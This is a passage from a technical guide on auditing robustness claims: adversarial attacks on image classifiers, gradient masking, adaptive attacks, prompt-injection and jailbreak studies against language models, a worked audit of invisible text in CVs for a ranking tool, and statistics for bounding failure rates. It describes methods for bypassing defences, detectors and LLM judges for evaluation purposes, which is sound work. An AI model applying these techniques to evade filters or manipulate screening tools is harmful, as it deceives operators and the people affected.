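3. Move every value a small step, say 2, in the direction that makes the answer worse. The value goes from 125 to 127, and in the next round to 129.
4. Project the result back into the set. Since 129 is outside the limit, it becomes 128.
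5. Repeat the last three steps, perhaps 100 times, and check whether the label has changed. If it has not, start again from another random point.

In symbols, with step size α and Π for the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Such tiny changes can be enough because their effects add up. Suppose the model's output were a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with weights of equal size but different signs. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one gets 3,072 small effects in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their total effect is typically about 55 times smaller (roughly the square root of 3,072). For small input changes, many real networks behave enough like a weighted sum for the attack to work.

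Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better than PGD. They also used the attack in a defence called adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

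### Attack suites and the upper bound

A tester who chooses PGD's settings badly will find few adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many of these failures to a fixed step size and the usual choice of loss, and proposes AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered images, guided only by the model's outputs.

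Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

Accuracy measured under any attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the attack then fools it on 400 of those. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 50% and has a counterexample for each of the 400 images. For the other 500 correctly labeled images, either no counterexample exists or the attack missed it. The true robust accuracy on the 1,000 images could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

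A second attack can lower the bound but never raise it, if the tester combines results image by image. Suppose the second attack also fools the classifier on 400 images, 300 of them the same as before. The two attacks together have then fooled it on 500 images, and the bound falls to 40%. Reporting the attacks separately would leave it at 50%.

Only a certificate can raise the lower bound on a model's robust accuracy. One small network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers tested with AutoAttack, has both a certificate and attack results. Its developers proved that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, and attacks reduce its measured accuracy to 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. The tradeoff is that its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

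### From "strong attacks failed" to "the system is robust"

Test reports often list some strong attacks, state that they failed and conclude that the system is robust. The conclusion follows only with four further premises:

1. The perturbation set covers the changes that real attackers would make.
2. The gradients would have led the attacks to a counterexample if there was one.
3. Attacks that break other models would also break this one if it could be broken.
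4. Future attackers will not search better than the testers did.

Limits on colour values poorly reflect what real attackers do. An attacker trying to fool a camera can rotate an object or put a sticker on it, and both change many pixels by far more than 8. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited. They defend it because it is exact, and because a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. Passing the test does not show that a model will withstand realistic attacks, so an auditor can use it to reject a general claim of robustness but not to accept one.

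Gradient-based attacks such as PGD can fail even when a classifier is not robust. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the highest. Multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000 leaves every decision the same, but moves the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and finds no adversarial inputs. Researchers call this gradient masking. Croce and Hein found that the gradients of one published CIFAR-10 defence were almost all zeros. When they divided its raw scores by a constant, which changes no decision, the same attack gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness.

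*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven appeared strong because attackers could not use their gradients. Some of these passed the image through a cleaning step that has no useful gradient, others added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

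Attackers can get around each of these. If a cleaning step returns nearly the same image, the attacker can run it as usual but leave it out when computing the gradient. If the defence is randomised, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, all within the threat model each paper stated.

They also listed five warning signs of masking. One is that an attack without gradients beats one with gradients. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit. An auditor who sees any of the five signs knows that the attack is malfunctioning. Seeing none of them is weaker evidence that there is no masking, although researchers began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*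 that the five signs do not cover every case of masking.

Researchers came to expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences that had been tested this way, and bypassed all of them with well-known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

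One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each network layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the gradient jump with the slightest change to the image, as its developers intended. They reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly shifted copies of each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

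Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each input and rejecting those whose class scores changed unusually. It had caught 71.4% of standard attacks, which tend to produce images that the model classifies with abnormally high or low confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images with the same class scores as an ordinary image from another class. After they refined this attack, the detector caught none of them. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences.

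Nobody can verify that future attackers won't find stronger attacks, but a defence can build up a track record. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited others to break their networks. RobustBench now lists a CIFAR-10 network from their paper at 44.04% accuracy under attack, compared with the 46% they first reported. A defence that loses two points over years of public attack deserves more confidence than one that only its developers have tested. Few defences hold up this well, though. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. According to the paper, adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models.

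### Current figures for image classifiers

For CIFAR-10 with pixel-value changes of up to 8/255, RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the best known result, which may come from an adaptive attack. The table shows a selection of these results.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse, an added filter | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
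| Network with a "neural ODE" layer (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (a different network from the one above) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) confirms that the top-ranked network was still first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in this category, the most recent from 2024, so progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed. Even the best network fails on more than a quarter of the photographs after changes that people hardly notice. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the RobustBench record is 42.66%.

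The maintainers of RobustBench argue that testers can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks, as long as they restrict the kinds of model they consider. In the table, the last two columns agree for plain adversarially trained networks. They differ where a developer has added an unusual component, by 2 points for MeanSparse and by 7 and 11 for two others. Equal columns may only mean that nobody has tried an adaptive attack on that model. Still, a reasonable rule for auditors is to accept a standard suite as a first estimate for a conventional network, and to insist on adaptive testing whenever the developer credits the robustness to an unusual component.

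### Language models

A small change to the colour values in a photograph of a frog doesn't change what it shows, so everyone agrees that the model should give the same answer. The size of a change to text is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed, since adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker who controls a document can also write anything in it. Researchers therefore have not agreed on a perturbation set (the range of changes a model should withstand) for language models, and the formula for robust accuracy can't be applied without one. Testers instead specify where the attacker may write, what the attacker wants the model to do and how many attempts are allowed, and report how often attacks succeed.

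Auditors mostly study prompt injections, which are planted in documents or web pages, and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against these attacks. Some defences add warnings to the model's instructions, and some train the model on known attacks. Others put a detector in front of the model or run a check meant to stay hidden from attackers. The original papers had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks or with generic search programs not adapted to the defence, and most reported attack success rates near zero.

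Nasr and colleagues used a loop that resembles PGD but needs no gradient. The attacker proposes texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best ones to propose better ones. In one version, a language model suggests the changes, and in another, a language model learns from its successes through reinforcement learning. They also tried gradient-based attacks, which were unreliable for text because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They also held an online competition with over 500 human participants.

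Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. For two that reword the model's instructions, the attack success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed list of injections and above 95% with the adaptive search. For a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a well-known jailbreak defence, failed every time. The most resistant detector let through 71% of attacks. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers, but stacking several did not solve the problem.

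On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in 100%. The comparison slightly favors the humans because it combines the results of many people and compares them with those of one program. Still, an auditor who relied on that program alone would have wrongly passed nearly a third of these cases.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another competition, with 464 participants and 13 models from 2025. Each of the 41 scenarios let the attacker control part of one document, such as an email or a code file, that an AI agent would read during a task. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.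 Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This 0.5% and the 96% from Nasr and colleagues measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that models have become safe. Nasr and colleagues measured how often an attacker succeeds after many tries at the same case, whereas Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by individual attempts, including beginners' first guesses. They also found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 500 attempts would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, but a low success rate per attempt gives little protection when attackers can keep trying.

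Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but they may spend longer than three weeks or find a method that no participant thought of, so the figures do not bound what a determined attacker could achieve.

### What the test report should record

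Two testers can attack the same model and honestly report results as different as 1% and 95%, so readers can interpret such figures only if the report describes the attacker as carefully as it describes the model.

Testing starts with the threat model, because the attacker's knowledge alone can change the result considerably. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task to expose injections. Their search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of this method and 95% of the time with full knowledge. An auditor should treat the 95% as the result, because security engineers normally assume that attackers know how a defence works. Designs leak, so engineers keep secret only things they can easily replace, such as keys.

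The report should also state the query budget, which is the number of inputs the testers tried per case. One widely used gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a text of 20 tokens. A tester who stops after 1,000 queries has completed less than 1% of that attack. Some systems fail after far fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised image classifier that mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier mislabelled it.

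To document how they adapted their attacks to a defence, testers should describe which parts of the defence they studied, why they expected it to fail, how they changed their attacks and which attempts did not work. Listing well-known attacks is not enough. Testers should also report how many people took part, how many hours they spent, and what experience and incentives they had. For example, the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran had $40,000 in prizes, so it does not measure the same thing as an afternoon of testing by two employees.

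Some checks apply to the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to confirm that it succeeds against an undefended copy of the model, that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise its success rate, and that success reaches 100% as the permitted change grows. They also advise reporting accuracy on clean inputs, since a filter that rejects every input resists all attacks but is useless. For language models, auditors should check how the testers counted successes. Testers often use another language model to judge the answers, and attacks can fool that model too, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

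### Hidden text in a job application

The ranking tool's claim about invisible text sets limits of 200 words, 5 points and 99% of applications. It is easier to test than most claims about language models because the perturbation set is defined and the auditor can measure success with ordinary code, without needing a judge.

The auditor should try other hidden text as well as hidden instructions, because the claim covers any invisible text. The tool's language model turns a CV into a list of numbers and takes no actions, so an instruction to rank the applicant first may raise the score less than a hidden list of skills. The auditor can find out which kind works by running a search that keeps whatever text raises the score.

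The auditor should attack the CV-screening tool using its fine-tuned weights and the code of the filter that removes invisible text, because a claim that holds against an attacker with this access also holds against one who knows less. A typical applicant knows little about the tool and never sees a score, but applicants share tricks online, and anyone with a recruiter's account can upload thousands of CVs and watch the scores. An attacker can also download the public language model that the company started from and use it to develop hidden text. Attacks developed on such a copy are often weak against the tool itself, so their failure would prove little about it.

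Before attacking the full tool, the auditor switches the filter off. If the search cannot raise scores even then, the search is at fault, and its failure against the filter would mean nothing. After that, testers read the filter's code and look for text that a person cannot see but that the filter lets through. The report might contain these entries, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
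| System | Version 2.3, from PDF upload to score |
| Attacker's goal | Raise one application's score by more than 5 points |
| Attacker's control | One PDF, up to 200 words invisible on the page |
| Attacker's knowledge | All weights and the filter's code |
| Query budget | 2,000 scored PDFs for each of 1,000 applications |
| Adaptation | Search redesigned twice after reading the filter; failed approaches listed |
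| Human effort | Four testers, 60 hours each, two with experience of breaking text filters |
| Control test | With the filter off, the search succeeded on 830 applications |
| Result | With the filter on, it succeeded on 30 applications |

At most 97% of these 1,000 applications therefore meet the 5-point limit, which is below the promised 99%. How far this result applies to the rest of last year's applications depends on how the 1,000 were sampled. If the search had succeeded on only 4 applications, the upper bound would have been 99.6%, and the auditor could have reported that this attack did not disprove the claim, but not that the claim was true.

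The company might respond by training the model on the 30 successful texts. Nasr and colleagues found that training on known attacks gave almost no protection against new ones, so the auditor would have to repeat the whole search. A better repair is to have the parser convert each page to an image and read the text from the image. Text that does not appear in the image then cannot reach the model, and a reviewer can confirm this from the code. The auditor can then concentrate on text that the parser can read but that is too faint or small for a recruiter to read.

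## Statistical bounds on failure rates

Applicants often alter their CV files without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by scanning a paper copy at an angle, converting a Word file to PDF or photographing a page with a phone. One claim about the ranking tool is that such changes move the score by more than 5 points in at most one case in a thousand. No attacker picks the file, so the auditor can test random cases instead of searching for the worst one, and a short calculation gives the number of tests needed.

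### From clean tests to a bound

This is an average-case claim, which has the form

P( the system fails on X ) ≤ p, for X drawn at random from D

Here D is a stated distribution of inputs, such as all the rescanned and reformatted CVs that reach the tool in a year, and p is 1 in 1,000. The bound can hold even if some CVs in D fail every time, as long as those CVs are rare.

Suppose the auditor draws n CVs at random from D and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor picks n large enough that a clean run would be a surprise if the claim were false:

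(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most 1 time in 1,000 takes 2,995 independent tests with no failures, and showing at most 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Statisticians call this the "rule of three" because the number of tests needed is close to 3/p when the claimed failure rate p is small.

If 2,995 tests produce no failures, an auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. This means that if the rate were higher, a run of 2,995 clean tests would happen less than 5% of the time. The claim is not necessarily 95% likely to be true, because that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the tests.

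Many public test sets for language models are too small for such claims. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviews eight of them. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, calculates how often a model would get through a test of a given size without a single failure:

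| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A run on AdvBench with no failures is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. The lowest upper bound it supports is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

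The word "certified" can also cover much weaker claims. *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies programs that control simulated robots. In one example, 45 runs without a failure are enough, because the permitted failure rate is 5% and the confidence level is only 90%. A reader needs both numbers to judge how strong the certificate is.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a claim of one failure in a billion needs about three billion clean runs. It proposes proving that the program is correct on most inputs and sampling only from the rest. If the unproved inputs make up a share w of the input distribution D and fail at rate r, the overall failure rate is w × r. If w is one in a million, r only has to be below 1 in 1,000, so 2,995 clean tests on the unproved inputs are enough.

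### When some tests fail

A few failures do not make the test useless. The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to k failures in n tests. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the one for clean runs.

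One failure in 2,995 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. To support the original claim, the auditor needs 4,742 tests if one fails and about 17,000 if ten fail. *CORE-RL* notes that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the measured failure rate approaches the permitted one.

A lower limit works the same way and can refute a claim. In the hidden-text test, the search succeeded on 30 of 1,000 applications, although the company had promised at most 1%. If those 1,000 were a random sample of last year's applications, the lower limit for the whole year is about 2.2%, so the company's claim is very probably false.

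Whatever the true failure rate is, the Clopper-Pearson interval contains it at least as often as its stated confidence level, as *AgentAssay* (2026) shows. Many evaluations instead report the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, an approximation that is unreliable for rare failures. After ten tests with no failures, for example, it gives a failure rate of 0% plus or minus 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

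The auditor also has to set the number of tests in advance. Suppose the plan is 2,995 tests, but after one failure the company asks the auditor to continue to 4,742. Either plan alone would pass a tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 about 5% of the time. Together they pass it 7.6% of the time, because a tool that fails the first plan can still pass the second.

### Tests that are not independent

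The formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose the auditor takes 120 CVs and rescans each one 25 times. The resulting 3,000 files are not independent tests, because if the parser reads a CV's layout correctly once, it will probably do so again.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 3,000 files carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends calculating the bound itself with a statistical model of the groups.

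*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction, clustered standard errors, for questions that share a text. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, only a method that modelled the groups explicitly gave correct intervals at every sample size. When a run has no failures, all the results are identical, so the auditor cannot estimate ρ from them. Collecting 2,995 different CVs and testing each once is simpler.

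Attempts by a human attacker are even less independent. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial.

### Graders that make mistakes

Ordinary code can count the ranking tool's failures, but chatbot testers often rely on another language model, called a judge, to classify answers as harmful or not.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from a simple relation. Let T be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and F the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Then

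judged failure rate = F + (T − F) × true failure rate

Suppose a judge flags 90% of failures (T) and 2% of acceptable answers (F), and the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The judge flags about 2.1% of all answers, and more than 95% of those flags are false alarms. A judge that misses failures can make the failure rate look too low. If T is 50% and F is zero, 2,995 answers without a flag support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

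If the auditor knows T and F, the equation gives the true rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues estimate both from a small set of human-labelled answers, then set a stricter pass mark to allow for errors in the estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

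That is useful for a model that fails a quarter of the time, but not for a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. In the example with F at 2%, the auditor would need such a precise estimate of F that people would have to label nearly 70,000 acceptable answers. Labelling 2,995 answers directly, without a judge, would take much less work.

When failures are rare, it makes more sense to have people check every answer the judge flags. False alarms then take a little time to review but do not affect the result, so the auditor only has to allow for failures the judge misses. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the auditor needs 3,328 clean tests instead of 2,995, and people have to read about 67 flagged answers.

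This only works if the 90% is right, and a judge's accuracy changes with what it reads:

- Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that a change in the style of the answers alone could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Answers altered to deceive the judge got past some judges every time.
- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-verified verdicts. On answers produced under attack, with varying models and topics, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance.
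- Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured T − F, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler also found a case in which a correction shared between two models confidently put the worse one ahead.

An auditor has to measure the judge's accuracy on answers that the system under test gives to the same kind of inputs used in the test.

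### Systems that change or answer at random

If the company fine-tunes the ranking tool's language model again, the bound lapses and the count of clean tests starts from zero.

Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail on one try and pass on the next. The report then has to state what counts as one test. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced harmful responses. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for that rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

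### When conditions of use differ from the test

A clean test bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts in the test sets scored about 0.18 for text similarity with each other and about 0.06 with the real queries, as expected given that most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. A failure rate on AdvBench therefore does not predict the failure rate in ordinary use, though Kaur points out that the test sets may still resemble real attacks.

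To apply a test's bound to real use, the auditor needs an assumption about how the inputs in use differ from those in the test. For example, if no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times as high. Suppose 30 of the 2,995 test CVs were phone photographs, and the company then launches a mobile app that raises their share from 1% to 20%. By the zero-failure formula, 30 tests without a failure show only that photographs fail less than 9.5% of the time. Photographs alone could therefore add almost 2 percentage points to the tool's overall failure rate, about twenty times the claimed maximum.

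Researchers study natural robustness by changing inputs in known ways. The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The tester reports how far accuracy drops. This is useful for comparing two classifiers or finding out that one performs poorly in fog. But the average over all 75 settings is not a failure rate in use, because it doesn't account for how often each condition occurs where the classifier is deployed.

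Other benchmarks use data in which the conditions actually changed. Tamponi and colleagues mention WILDS, a collection for testing such distribution shifts, and describe a study of a network that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on other images from the same hospital and on a collection from the United States. Such a comparison can reveal a problem that more tests in Shenzhen would never find, but it does not identify the cause, because the American patients differed from the Chinese ones and their images also showed other lung diseases.

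An overall rate can also hide a group for which the system works badly. If 2% of applicants write their CVs in a script that the parser reads poorly, and the tool fails on 4% of those CVs, this group adds only 0.8 failures per 1,000 CVs to the overall rate. The tool could meet its claim of 1 in 1,000 while failing these applicants at forty times the claimed rate. To support 1 in 1,000 for each of ten groups, the auditor needs 2,995 clean tests from every group, or 29,950 in all. There may not be that many CVs from small groups, in which case the report should give the weaker bound that the available tests support.

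Even a well-chosen sample becomes outdated, because applicants change their software, phones and habits. Companies can monitor this gradual change, called drift, by tracking the inputs, such as the share of photographs or the average length of a CV, or by repeating the robustness test on recent applications. Tracking inputs is quick and inexpensive, but it does not show whether the tool copes with the change. Repeating the test takes longer. With 300 new CVs a month, one month without failures supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, and it takes ten such months to get back to 1 in 1,000. By then the early results may no longer apply. Since the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, most companies will need both kinds of monitoring.

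### The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview (ISO/IEC, 2021), Part 2 covers formal proof (ISO/IEC, 2023), and Part 3 covers statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025). They issued Part 3 as a draft in December 2025, and voting closed in April 2026.

The draft requires an organisation to describe the domain in which it intends to use the system and the changes the system should withstand. It distinguishes unusual inputs within the domain from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, speech with background noise is an unusual input within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. A different mix of ordinary inputs also counts as a change, for example if 80% of the speakers are men when the developers expected half.

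The organisation then chooses whether to measure how far performance drops between normal and changed conditions, count how often the output changes when testers alter an input, or estimate the probability of a failure. With any of these methods, it has to set the threshold before the assessment. It also has to test meaningful combinations of changes and repeat the assessment regularly on data from actual use, more often where the risk is higher.

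Fixing the threshold first prevents a company from choosing one that its system happens to meet. But the draft counts a system as robust if the *measured* failure rate is below the threshold. Taken literally, this means ten tests without a failure would satisfy a threshold of 1 in 1,000. An auditor who follows the draft should compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit instead. The draft acknowledges that statistical methods, unlike some formal ones, provide no guarantee. Its short passage on adversarial robustness names standard gradient attacks but omits attacks adapted to a particular defence.

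### Why a low average rate does not stop an attacker

Suppose a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and an attacker sends a thousand of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts, which a program can do in an afternoon, has a 95% chance of causing at least one. An auditor needs about the same number of tests, all without a failure, to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

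Failed attacks can support a claim of security, but only if the attackers would probably have succeeded against a weak system. Kaur gives an invented example of a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If this team cannot break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on 1 in 2,000. A team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails. A control test on a model known to be unsafe shows how good a team is, but Kaur says almost no laboratory reports the result.

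### Forecasting failures from small samples

Auditors often cannot make as many attempts as attackers can, so researchers have tried to predict the result of many attempts from a few. The obvious method, putting each harmful request's measured success rate into the formula above, is inaccurate for requests that never succeeded in the test because it treats their success rate as exactly zero.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a curve to the spread of success rates across requests, so that a request with no successes in 100 attempts still has some chance of succeeding later. If a share A of the requests has succeeded within n attempts, they predict that after N attempts the share will be

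1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve. With A = 60% after 100 attempts and α = 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, their forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

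The attack that did better on the first attempt did not always stay ahead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters was less successful at first than a trained attack program, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

The forecasts predict what the judge will count as a success, and the judge has more chances to make a mistake over many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeatedly sent unchanged requests to a model. A check that only looked for refusal phrases counted success on 100% of the requests, a language model judge on 50%, and an informal manual review on 42%.

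*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures that have not yet occurred in any test. A model that refuses a request still assigns some small probability p to the harmful answer, and the developer can read this probability from the model's computations. The method takes the ten highest values of −log(−log p). These lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests, so extending the line estimates how probable the harmful answer is for the most dangerous request in a much larger set.

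Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. This margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, which won't hold when attackers adapt to the model.

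For still rarer failures, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, split one very unlikely event into a chain of likelier ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might be split into nine stages, each with a 1 in 10 probability given the stage before. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate each stage, and multiplying the nine results gives the total probability. The method requires white-box access, because the stages are defined by the model's internal values, and they have tried it only on very small models with up to four layers. It was usually more accurate than an older method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The older method, which tends to overestimate, did better when missing a danger was treated as much worse than a false alarm.

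## Mathematical proof of robustness

For some networks, a proof can rule out failures across a whole set of inputs. An attack can produce a failure, and sampling can bound how often failures occur, but neither can rule them out across the set. Programs called neural network verifiers take a network's weights, a perturbation set and a property that the output should have, then try to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. They may return a certificate, a counterexample or neither.

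### Local robustness, global robustness and correctness

A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The claim has to specify how to measure distance. One common choice is the largest change to any single value, as in the earlier limit of 8 on each colour value. Another is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

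A certificate of local robustness for one photograph of a ship does not cover a different photograph. Developers therefore run the verifier on each image in a test set and report the share of images it certifies.

Global robustness would require the same for every possible x. No classifier that uses more than one label can meet it if its inputs vary continuously, because two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close. But the requirement makes sense when the output is a number, such as a score. A company could promise that no change of size ε to any application moves its score by more than 5 points.

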